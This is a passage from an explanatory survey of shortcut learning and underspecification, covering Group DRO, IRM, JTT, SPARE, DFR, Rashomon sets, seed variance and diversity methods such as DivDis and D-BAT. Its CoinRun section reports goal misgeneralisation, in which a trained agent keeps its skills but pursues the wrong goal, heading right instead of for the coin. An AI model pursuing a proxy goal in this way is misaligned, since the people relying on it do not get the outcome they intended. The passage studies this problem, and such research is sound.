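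*Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022) tested a situation closer to shortcut learning by giving networks two sources of visual information and blurring one of them at first. Networks that started with a long period of blur still did worse after another 180 passes through the training data without it. Parts of these networks continued to respond only to the source that had been unblurred from the beginning. The lasting damage was greater in deeper networks, which also had the larger shortcut bias in Hermann and colleagues' experiments.

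A core feature differs from a blurred source because it is present in full from the start and is only harder to learn. Achille and colleagues also found that networks that began training with upside-down images or scrambled labels recovered almost completely. Early training may therefore fix which details a network extracts from an image more firmly than it fixes the link between those details and the label. If so, a network that relies on a shortcut but has also learned to extract the core feature may need only a new link from that feature to the label, which is much easier to provide than a new network.

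## Training methods that reduce reliance on shortcuts, 2019–2026

Between 2019 and 2023, researchers published five well-known methods for reducing reliance on shortcuts. One retrains only the part of the network that maps features to labels. Three give more weight to training examples where the shortcut fails, and one aims to find features that have the same relationship to the label across several data sources.

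The methods differ most in the labels they need. Ordinary training needs only the right answer for each example, but some of these methods also need a group label. In the Waterbirds dataset, the group label gives the combination of bird type and background in each image.

### Group DRO

Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds to test group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO. Instead of the average loss over all examples, it minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest one:

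min over θ of max over g of (1/n_g) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

Here g is a group, n_g is its size, and the sum covers only the examples in that group.

An earlier algorithm picked out the worst group at every step, which could make training unstable. Sagawa and colleagues shift attention gradually instead. Their algorithm gives each group a weight q_g, with the weights adding up to 1, and repeats three operations:

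1. Measure the loss ℓ_g on examples from a group.
2. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η ℓ_g), where η is a step size, then rescale all the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. Adjust the network's parameters, with each group's examples counting in proportion to its weight.

The table shows one update with invented losses, a step size of 0.5 and a starting weight of 25% for each group. It updates all four groups at once, whereas the published algorithm updates them one example at a time.

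| Group | Share of training data | Loss | exp(0.5 × loss) | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 73.0% | 0.1 | 1.051 | 16.1% |
| Landbirds on water | 3.8% | 1.0 | 1.649 | 25.3% |
| Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 2.0 | 2.718 | 41.7% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22.0% | 0.2 | 1.105 | 16.9% |

The four multipliers add up to 6.523, and dividing each by that total gives the new weights. Waterbirds on land now have 41.7% of the weight, compared with 1.2% in ordinary training. If the losses stayed the same, a second update would raise this to 59.4%. In practice, the group's loss falls as the network learns to recognise those birds, and the weight moves to whichever group then has the highest loss.

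#### Preventing memorisation

Group DRO brought little benefit with the usual training settings. The network memorised every training image, so the training loss was close to zero in every group and the method had nothing left to correct. On CelebA, where the task is to tell blond from dark hair and the smallest group is blond men, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with or without Group DRO.

Group DRO worked much better once Sagawa and colleagues stopped the network from memorising its training examples. One way was to penalise large parameters, at 10,000 times the usual strength on Waterbirds. A network penalised this strongly cannot fit every example, and the training method determines which ones it gets wrong. Ordinary training led to errors mainly on the exceptions to the shortcut, with a worst-group accuracy of 35.7% on the training images and 21.3% on the test images. Group DRO raised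 these figures to 97.5% and 84.6%.

The remaining gap between training and test accuracy was widest for the smallest group. The researchers therefore added C/√n_g to each group's loss, where C is a constant and n_g is the group's size, so that training would give small groups more weight. With C set to 2, this adds 0.27 to the loss for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on the test images rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

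After a wider hyperparameter search, Group DRO reached 91.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 63.7% for ordinary training. On MultiNLI, with groups defined by the label and whether a negation word was present, it reached 77.7%, compared with 66.4%. Its average accuracy was lower than that of ordinary training by 3.5 percentage points on Waterbirds and 1.4 on MultiNLI.

Much of the gain on images comes from simply drawing training examples equally often from every group, which gave a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% on Waterbirds and 83.3% on CelebA. On MultiNLI, the same method gave 64.8%, slightly worse than ordinary training.

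Both methods need a group label for every training example, which Ye and colleagues call a strong assumption, but the labels do not have to be perfect. In one test on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the gender label with a label for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant attributes, such as eyeglasses. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct groups and 37.8% for ordinary training under the same penalty.

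### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of label, which records where each example came from. Developers usually lose this information when they shuffle their data together before training. Suppose that 80% of the cows photographed in one country stand on grass, and 90% in another. The link between cows and grass varies between the countries, but a cow's shape identifies it in both.

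The paper illustrates the idea with a numerical example. A quantity Y depends on X₁, and X₂ depends on Y:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²

X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

The aim is to predict Y. X₁ also has variance σ², which is 10 in one source of data (an "environment") and 20 in the other. The best linear rule in each environment has these weights:

| Inputs used | Weights when σ² = 10 | Weights when σ² = 20 |
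|---|---|---|
| X₁ alone | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ alone | 0.952 | 0.976 |
| Both | 0.091 on X₁, 0.909 on X₂ | 0.048 on X₁, 0.952 on X₂ |

Only the rule that uses X₁ alone is the same in both environments, but it is far less accurate on the training data. Its average squared error is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while the rules that use both inputs have errors below 1. Ordinary training therefore puts most of the weight on X₂. If something in a new environment set X₂ to a million, the prediction would be very wrong. Arjovsky and colleagues show that minimising the error in the worst environment would not help either, because it amounts to minimising some weighted average of the errors across environments.

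Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) instead looks for a representation Φ, a way of turning the input into features, for which one classifier is the best possible in every environment. Searching for this directly is hard, since each candidate representation would require finding the best classifier in each environment. The practical version multiplies the model's output by a number w, fixed at 1, and minimises

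Σ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ (slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) at w = 1)² ]

where Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If scaling the output slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some environment, the slope there is not zero and the model pays a penalty. A rule that multiplies X₂ by 0.96 is slightly too high for the first environment and slightly too low for the second, so it incurs a penalty in both. The rule that uses X₁ alone incurs none.

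Invariant risk minimization (IRM) doesn't require anyone to identify or label the spurious feature, but that feature's correlation with the label has to differ between training environments. If the environments were photos from two countries, and 90% of the cows in both countries stood on grass, comparing them would give no reason to reject grass as a cue for cows.

### Using the network's early mistakes

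Both Group DRO and IRM require extra labels for all the training data. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, found a substitute in the mistakes of a partly trained network, which tend to include the exceptions to the shortcut. Just Train Twice (JTT) has two stages:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way for a limited time and list the training examples it gets wrong.
2. Train a final network on the same data, with each listed example repeated a set number of times.

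Just Train Twice (JTT) lists the training examples that its first model misclassifies. On Waterbirds, this list contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). Waterbirds on land made up 19.1% of the list but only 1.2% of the training data. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds and from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA. Across four datasets, it closed 75% of the gap in worst-group accuracy between ordinary training and Group DRO.

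JTT's list of misclassified images included many that fit the shortcut. Based on the published percentages, it had about 260 images, more than half of which were waterbirds on water. The network probably misclassified these because waterbirds of any kind are less common in the data. Removing them from the list lowered worst-group accuracy to 80.7%, so correcting the imbalance between the two labels contributed to JTT's success. The list included only about 70 of the 184 landbirds on water, which are exceptions to the shortcut.

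#### Separating groups by the network's output

Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias*, looked for the groups in the network's outputs instead of its errors. They proved that in a simple two-layer network, a feature's influence on the output grows steadily at the start of training. For a core feature, the rate is proportional to

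(strength of the feature)² × (number of examples with the label)

For a spurious feature, it is proportional to

(strength of the feature)² × (examples with the label − examples with the other label)

where both counts include only examples that have the feature. In Waterbirds, water appears behind 1,057 waterbirds and 184 landbirds, a difference of 873, and there are 1,113 waterbirds in total. If the bird and the background were equally strong signals, the bird would gain influence slightly faster. Water takes the lead if its squared strength is more than about 1.3 times the bird's, which is plausible when the background fills most of the picture. This is only an illustration, because the proof assumes features that are unrelated to one another.

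When the background leads, it pushes the outputs for waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land in opposite directions, so the two groups separate within the first pass or two through the data. The method, SPARE (separate early and resample), uses this:

1. Train for one or two passes.
2. Within each label, cluster the examples by the network's output.
3. Train with examples from smaller clusters drawn more often.

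SPARE raised worst-group accuracy from 62.6% to 91.6% on Waterbirds and from 47.7% to 90.3% on CelebA. The same researchers reported that it required about as much computation as ordinary training, while JTT required five or six times as much.

### Retraining only the last layer

The final layer of a typical image classifier adds up the features computed by the earlier layers, with a weight for each. Kirichenko and colleagues found that replacing this layer was often enough. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), works as follows:

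1. Train the whole network in the ordinary way, without group labels.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest unchanged.
3. Train a new last layer on a small set of examples in which every group is equally common.

For Waterbirds, the small set came from the 1,199 validation images, which developers normally use only to choose settings. The researchers trained the layer ten times on different balanced samples, with a penalty that reduces its reliance on irrelevant features, and averaged the weights. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. Retraining the last layer of a large ImageNet network took only minutes on one processor, after a single pass to compute the features.

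| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds, ordinary training → method | CelebA, ordinary training → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Every training and validation example | 63.7% → 91.4% | 47.8% → 88.9% |
| JTT | Validation examples, to choose settings | 72.6% → 86.7% | 47.2% → 81.1% |
| SPARE | Validation examples, to choose when to cluster | 62.6% → 91.6% | 47.7% → 90.3% |
| DFR | Validation examples, to train the last layer | 74.9% → 92.9% | 46.9% → 88.3% |

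These worst-group accuracies come from four studies, whose results for ordinary training on Waterbirds differ by up to 12 points. A difference of a point or two between methods is therefore weak evidence that one is better. IRM is not in the table because researchers usually measure its accuracy in a new environment instead.

#### What the success of DFR implies

A new last layer can only reweight features that the network already computes. DFR's success therefore means ordinary training had produced features good enough to recognise the birds, but the old last layer gave them too little weight. This is stronger evidence than a probe's result because the new layer makes the model's predictions, and those predictions stay accurate when the background changes.

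One limit on this conclusion is that the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they may already have had useful features before training on Waterbirds. On images that pair a digit with a harder object, Kirichenko and colleagues got similar results without pretraining, with one exception. When the digit always matched the label and the object was a car or truck, the hardest of the three kinds they tried, a new last layer could not recover the object with high accuracy.

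The network may also represent a core feature too weakly for reweighting to be enough. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet network on the pictures repainted in the styles of paintings, the share of shape choices rose from 21.4% to 34.0%, compared with 81% when the whole network is trained on them. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined DFR on medical data and concluded that it can improve accuracy on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

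Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets and found that their benefit depends on what is wrong with the data. Balancing the data for the last layer alone improved worst-group accuracy by an average of 8.1 points on datasets with spurious correlations. It made no difference on datasets whose main problem was that some kinds of example were rare. On those, balancing the data for the earlier layers helped by 1.1 points.

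### Carefully tuned ordinary training

A method for reducing reliance on shortcuts can look better than it is if researchers compare it with poorly tuned ordinary training. To check for this, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built a common test called DomainBed, described in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. It has seven image datasets, each divided into domains such as photographs and cartoons. Researchers train each network on all but one domain and test it on the remaining one. The first version covered ordinary training and eight special methods, and required training 45,900 networks.

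In Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's comparison, ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy on domains not seen in training. The best method designed to generalize to new domains scored 67.2%, while IRM scored 66.0% and Group DRO 65.5%. On Beery and colleagues' camera-trap pictures, ordinary training, IRM and Group DRO all scored between 47.0% and 47.9%. On four datasets, ordinary training also beat the best results that other researchers had published for methods designed to generalize. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning.

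Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared invariant risk minimization (IRM) with ordinary training on Colored MNIST and found that the result depended on how they chose each method's settings. When they used held-back data from the training domains, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM could produce a better model, but they could not identify it from accuracy on the training domains. They therefore argue that a training method is incomplete unless it comes with a rule for choosing its settings.

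The DomainBed results are compatible with those on Waterbirds because the two benchmarks measure different things. DomainBed reports average accuracy in a new domain, and its version of Group DRO treats each domain as a group, without separating examples that follow a shortcut from those that break it. In most of its datasets, the domains differ in how the images look, and nobody deliberately tied a cue to the label. The results show that a method can correct a known shortcut without making a model generally more reliable in new settings.

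### When group labels are missing

JTT needs no group labels on the training data, but it needs group labels to choose settings such as the length of the first stage. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, JTT's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA. Both results are lower than those they reported for ordinary training, but they had tuned ordinary training using group labels. Choosing by average accuracy tends to favour longer training and weaker penalties, which allow more memorisation.

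Just Train Twice (JTT) can work well with few group labels. On Waterbirds, it reached 86.9% worst-group accuracy with group labels for a tenth of the validation set (119 images), but only 76.0% with half that number.

*Change is Hard* tested training methods without any group labels. Methods that need groups had to treat each class as a single group, so Group DRO on Waterbirds balanced waterbirds against landbirds and ignored the backgrounds. The researchers chose settings by worst-class accuracy, which is the model's lowest accuracy on any class.

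| Method, with no group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average of 12 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1% | 57.6% | 59.9% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 48.3% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 68.3% | 64.5% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 73.7% | 66.2% |

JTT lost almost all its advantage. Another method, LISA, normally blends pairs of training examples that have the same label but come from different groups, or that come from the same group but have different labels. Without group labels, LISA scored exactly the same on all 12 datasets as Mixup, which blends examples regardless of group.

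Group DRO and DFR kept some of their advantage, but their average results overstate how well they correct shortcuts. More than half of Group DRO's average gain comes from CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset on which its worst-group accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 41.7% for ordinary training. *Change is Hard* lists CheXpert as having unequal numbers of examples per label and some rare kinds of patient, but no spurious correlation. Balancing the labels is enough to improve worst-group accuracy on this dataset.

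DFR's score on Waterbirds should also be read with some caution, because the validation images show each kind of bird equally often on both backgrounds. A model that relies on the background therefore does badly on them, even if nobody has labelled the groups. An ordinary validation set would contain the same shortcut as the training data, which would make this reliance harder to detect.

The choice of settings mattered more than the choice of method. Across six datasets, choosing settings by worst-class accuracy gave worst-group accuracy an average of 1.8 points lower than the best possible choice, while choosing them by overall accuracy gave results 15.0 points lower. On CelebA, the gaps were 5.0 and 18.6 points. Developers can use worst-class accuracy without knowing anything about the groups, since it requires only the ordinary class labels.

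*Change is Hard* also found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a given label that are correct. In medicine, such a model could catch more cases in a neglected group but also raise more false alarms.

SPARE offers some evidence that shortcuts can be reduced without group labels. Researchers applied it to a version of ImageNet with nine broad categories and no known shortcuts. In the clusters that formed early in training, they noticed that the network associated green leaves with insects and mistook many frogs for insects. They then labelled the backgrounds by hand to measure the effect. SPARE raised accuracy from 80.8% to 92.3% on frogs that did not fit this association, and from 91.7% to 92.9% on insects that did not fit it. JTT achieved the same accuracy on these frogs but lowered accuracy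 on the insects to 75.0%. People still had to interpret the clusters, as they do with grouped heatmaps.

### Several shortcuts at once

Correcting one shortcut can make a network rely more on another. UrbanCars is a dataset designed to test this. The task is to classify cars as urban or country, and the images have two spurious features: the background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

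| Method | Group labels for training | Worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 28.4% |
| DFR | A balanced part of the training data | 44.5% |
| JTT | None | 55.8% |
| Group DRO | All the training data, for both features | 75.2% |
| SPARE | None | 76.9% |

JTT's results depended on how long its first stage lasted. After one pass through the data, its final network lost 8.1 points of accuracy when the background was unusual for the car, and 13.3 points when the second object was unusual. After two passes, the losses were 23.3 and 5.3 points. The longer first stage reduced reliance on the object and increased reliance on the background. Yang and colleagues suggest that JTT finds too few exceptions and has to repeat them many times, which strengthens any other correlation those examples happen to share.

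SPARE's accuracy fell by 5.3 points with an unusual background, 3.1 with an unusual object and 8.9 with both. These drops imply a worst-group accuracy of about 88%, but the same paper reports 76.9%. Both figures are well above JTT's.

Group DRO did well because it had labels for both features. This approach becomes impractical with many shortcuts, because each additional binary feature doubles the number of groups. Two labels and ten binary features make 2,048 groups, many of which would be empty in a dataset the size of Waterbirds.

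### Small datasets with few exceptions

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared corrections under conditions closer to those in medicine. They used small image datasets with very strong shortcuts and kept the same shortcuts in the validation data. They tested Group DRO, DFR and three methods that use explanations of the model's decisions:

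- P-ClArC finds the direction in the network's activations that corresponds to the spurious feature and removes it.
- RR-ClArC finds the same direction and adds a penalty during training when the output is sensitive to it.
- Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD) generates versions of an image with the smallest changes that would alter the model's decision, and uses such images to extend the training data.

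Every method except CFKD needs group labels. Delzer and Bender ran those methods once with the true labels and once with labels from SpRAy, which groups heatmaps. SpRAy had trouble with complex features and very small groups, the cases where developers most need help finding the exceptions.

The methods based on explanations generally did better than Group DRO and DFR, and CFKD was the most consistent. Bender and colleagues had introduced CFKD in 2023, so an independent comparison would carry more weight. Like RoentMod, CFKD depends on the quality of its edited images.

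Choosing settings was unreliable because validation sets can contain very few images from the rarest group. If the 1,199 validation images in Waterbirds had the same proportions as the training data, only about 14 would show waterbirds on land. Misclassifying one more of those images would lower the group's accuracy by about 7 points, which is more than the difference between many of the methods.

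## Choosing among models that fit the data equally well, 2020–2026

Group DRO, last-layer retraining and the other corrections produce a single model. Some researchers think the underlying problem in cases of underspecification, where several rules fit the data equally well, is requiring a single model at all.

In 2001, the statistician Leo Breiman observed that many different models can be almost equally accurate on the same data, and that each may suggest a different explanation of how the data arose. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses contradict each other. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) explains that Breiman was warning against treating one accurate model as a description of the world.

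Researchers now call all the models whose error is within a small margin of the best one a "Rashomon set". *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) separates three questions about such a set: how many models it contains, how much their predictions differ, and how much the input features they rely on differ. Models can make the same predictions while relying on different features. In the stars-and-moons example, a rule based on shape and a rule based on location agree on every picture where the shapes are in their usual locations.

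### Retraining with a different random seed

D'Amour and colleagues illustrate underspecification with a standard model of an epidemic. In its early stages, the number of infections grows at the rate

β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which infected people pass on the disease and D is the number of days they stay infectious. Early case counts reveal the difference between the two terms but not β or D separately. The table shows three pairs of values that would fit the same early data. The last column follows from the model's equations, which give a peak of 1 − (1 + ln R)/R, where R = βD.

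| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | Early growth per day | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 0.20 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 48% |

A program that fits a model to the early data will return one of these pairs, depending on its starting values. Data other than the case counts, such as how long patients remain infectious, would identify the correct pair.

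D'Amour and colleagues then looked for the same problem in neural networks. If a network uses a shortcut only because the data favour it, as with the doctors' ink marks, then retraining it should reproduce the fault. They trained each network many times, changing little more than the random seed, and compared the results on ordinary and shifted tests.

| Task | Models | Ordinary test | Shifted test |
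|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, ResNet-50 | 50 | 75.9% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Heavily pixelated images: 19.7% correct, standard deviation 2.4 points |
| ImageNet photographs, larger network with more pretraining | 30 | 86.2% correct, standard deviation 0.1 points | Altered contrast: 46.2% correct, standard deviation 1.9 points |
| Similarity of two sentences, BERT | 100 | Correlation with human ratings: 0.87 to 0.90 | Correlation with the share of women in each occupation: 0.3 to 0.7 |

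For the sentence task, the researchers had models score how similar "a doctor is walking" was to "a woman is walking" and to "a man is walking", and did the same for other occupations. They checked whether the difference between the two scores followed US employment statistics. Some models relied on gender much more than others, but this reliance was only weakly related to their accuracy. A model could therefore do the task well without a strong gender stereotype.

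Some variation between training runs is noise from a finite test set. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) estimated how much for BERT on a sentence-pair task. For the smaller version of BERT, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 points between runs, but only 0.21 points would remain on an unlimited test set. For the larger version, 2.08 of 2.24 points would remain. This noise is also too small to explain the results on pixelated images. ImageNet's ordinary test set has 50,000 images, so chance alone would give a standard deviation of at most about 0.2 points.

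McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found even greater variation on the HANS test in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of BERT on MultiNLI, and all scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the ordinary test. They then tested whether each copy could tell that "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy on such sentences ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%.

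According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), some copies of the model used grammar relatively successfully, while the others treated sentences more like unordered collections of words. Earlier research had found that the two kinds occupy separate low-error regions of parameter space. If so, a little extra training probably would not turn one kind into the other.

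D'Amour and colleagues also studied a model that predicts acute kidney injury from hospital records. Doctors order tests at different times for patients who need close monitoring, so a model can use the timing as a cue. When the researchers shifted the times in the records and removed blood tests not directly relevant to diagnosis, performance fell and varied more between models. In two models that differed only in their random seed, most of the decisions that changed were for different patients or at different times. A version trained without the time information did just as well on the ordinary test, so the model didn't need to rely on timing to reach that accuracy.

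### People whose prediction depends on the choice of model

Marx and colleagues measured how much the choice between similar models matters to individuals. They start with the most accurate classifier and consider every alternative whose error rate is at most ε higher. They define two measures:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of people who would get a different prediction from at least one of the alternatives.
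- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that could change if a single alternative replaced the original classifier.

Their small example has 100 people and two yes-or-no features, with 25 people for each combination. The outcome is positive for people with exactly one of the two features. A linear classifier, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold, can get at most three of the four groups right. It can do this in four ways, each with 75% accuracy. Any two of these classifiers disagree about 50 people, so discrepancy is 50%. Each person's prediction depends on which classifier is used, so ambiguity is 100%.

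Marx and colleagues applied both measures to models that predict whether people will be arrested again. The best linear classifier was wrong about a third of the time on records of 5,380 people from the COMPAS dataset. Among alternatives at most one percentage point less accurate, ambiguity was 44% and discrepancy was 17%. Across eight datasets, ambiguity ranged from 4% to 53%. In one dataset on violent crime, the choice of model could change the prediction for 72.9% of African-Americans but only 37.2% of white people.

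A person counts as affected if even one unusual alternative model changes their prediction, so an ambiguity of 44% does not mean that 44% of the predictions are close to a coin toss. Rearrest is also hard to predict, so models can disagree more. Marx and colleagues prove that discrepancy cannot exceed twice the original classifier's error rate plus ε. That limit is about 66% in the COMPAS example, but it would be 5% for a classifier with 2% error and the same ε. Low discrepancy therefore does not show that a model is free of shortcuts, since accurate models can agree on ordinary data and still depend on different cues.

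Checking only a sample of models can also make the problem look smaller than it is. When Marx and colleagues trained 1,100 classifiers with different penalties, they found an ambiguity of only 10% and a discrepancy of 7%. The higher figures came from an algorithm that searched all linear classifiers for alternatives. D'Amour and colleagues likewise regard their experiments with random seeds as a conservative test.

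One response is to choose among the equally accurate models by a second criterion. For example, *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) notes that researchers search Rashomon sets for less discriminatory models. But a second criterion may not single out one model. When Marx and colleagues chose COMPAS models by how similar their accuracy was across ethnic groups, 102 models still came within 1% of the best result.

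### CoinRun and learned goals

The same problem can affect what a system learns to pursue. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error to take actions that earn a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right end.

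"Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" therefore earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. They argue this could be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can do more harm.

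The "goal" here describes the agent's behaviour, and other descriptions may also fit. For example, the agent might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level, but further experiments supported "move right".

An agent can also pick up coins without aiming for them, because they are in its path. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similar agent collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and kept moving to the right after passing it, so its small advantage may have come from avoiding hazards better.

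Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in only 2% of training levels made the agent pursue it much more often. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), placing coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find them elsewhere too. An agent trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze needed more variety. It continued to use location as a guide until the researchers varied the cheese's position within quite a large region around that corner.

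Another maze experiment removed location as a cue. The agent learned to reach a yellow line, and the researchers then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the designers wanted the agent to seek yellow things or lines. The training reward was the same for both goals.

### Training several models to differ

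When several rules fit the data equally well, one solution is to learn several and choose between them later. The simplest way to do this is to train an ensemble of models with different random seeds, but the models can all learn the same shortcut. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, using pictures made from four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing, and a photograph of the kind Shah and colleagues used. Each block alone was enough to predict the label. The researchers trained 32 networks with different seeds, and all 32 relied only on the digit.

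These networks agreed, while copies of BERT with different seeds varied widely on HANS. This is probably because the seed can decide between rules that are about equally easy to learn, whereas every seed leads to the same rule when it is much easier than the others.

Teney and colleagues therefore added a penalty for similarity, training the models together to minimise

Σ lossᵢ + λ Σ ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ

The first sum is the usual loss of each model. The second is a penalty summed over every pair of models and every training example. The gradient ∇gᵢ measures how much model i's top score would change if each part of its input changed slightly. If two models respond to the same parts of a picture in the same way, the product ∇gᵢ · ∇gⱼ is large. The models must all label the training pictures correctly, but the penalty makes their answers diverge on pictures that differ from these.

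The table shows the accuracy of the best model in each group on test pictures where only one block predicts the label. The first row is a practical upper limit, from networks trained on pictures where only that block was informative.

| | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with one informative block | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
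| 32 models with the penalty | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |

The gains were much smaller on real photographs of activities such as climbing, where the test pictures showed the same activities in different places. The best of 64 models scored 67.1% with the penalty and 64.9% without it. Teney and colleagues used the test results to identify the best model, so these figures show what a perfect choice could achieve, and a developer would need some other way to choose.

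#### DivDis

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, introduced a method, DivDis, that includes the choice. It uses one network with several final layers, called heads, which share everything before them. It needs labelled training data and unlabelled data from the setting where the model will be used. The training objective is

Σ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σ I(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ Σ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y))

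The first term makes every head predict the training labels. The second applies to the unlabelled data and penalises mutual information, which measures how much one head's answers reveal about another's:

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled images for which one head answers a and the other answers b. The third term keeps each head's mix of answers close to an expected mix p(y), so a head cannot differ from the other just by giving every image the same answer.

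Suppose that the training images show only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The unlabelled images contain all four combinations of bird and background in equal numbers. If the first head reads the background, the second has these options, among others:

| Rule used by the second head | Images on which the heads disagree | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Read the background | None | 1 bit |
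| Answer "waterbird" if either the bird or the background suggests it | Waterbirds on land | 0.31 bits |
| Read the bird | Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water | 0 bits |
| Give the opposite of the first head's answer | All | 1 bit |

The first three rules fit the training labels perfectly, and the rule based on the bird has the lowest penalty. The last row shows why Lee and colleagues did not simply reward disagreement. A head that always gives the opposite answer to the first head still uses the background, and its answers can be predicted perfectly from the first head's.

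DivDis then selects a head in three steps:

1. Rank the unlabelled images by how much the heads disagree about them.
2. Ask a person to label a few of the images at the top of the list.
3. Keep the head that gets most of these right.

In the example, the images at the top would all have mismatched backgrounds. One correctly labelled image of a waterbird in a forest would be enough to choose the head that relies on the bird, though Lee and colleagues normally used 16 labels. They also suggest using heatmaps to choose a head. When each picture combined a digit with a photograph, one head focused on the digit and the other on the photograph, so a person who knew which half mattered could choose between them after seeing a single training picture.

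DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.4% on a version of Waterbirds whose training set contained no exceptions to the match between bird type and background. An ordinary ensemble of two models reached 34.8%, and choosing the better of the two raised this only to 36.0%, because both had the same fault. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis did better than last-layer retraining did with 128.

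DivDis had less of an advantage on the usual version of Waterbirds, where the training data contain exceptions. When the researchers chose settings by worst-group accuracy, it scored 85.6%, about a point below Just Train Twice. When they chose by average accuracy, it scored 81.0%, 18.5 points above Just Train Twice. On CelebA, DivDis scored 55.0% either way, far below Just Train Twice with group labels. Lee and colleagues designed the method for data that several rules fit well, and they do not expect it to produce varied heads when only one rule does.

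#### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method called D-BAT. It trains the first model in the ordinary way, then trains a second model to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. For two categories, the penalty on each unlabelled image is

A = −log [p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two models' probabilities for each category. The expression in brackets is the probability of getting different answers if each model's answer were drawn at random from its probabilities. Suppose the first model is 99% confident that a landbird on water is a waterbird. If the second model is equally confident of the same answer, the penalty is 3.92. At 50% confidence it is 0.69, and at 99% confidence in "landbird" it is 0.02.

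Pagliardini and colleagues prove that this works in a simple case where colour and shape predict the label equally well. If the first model uses only colour, the second will use only shape. The proof requires unlabelled examples that combine colours and shapes in ways the training data do not.

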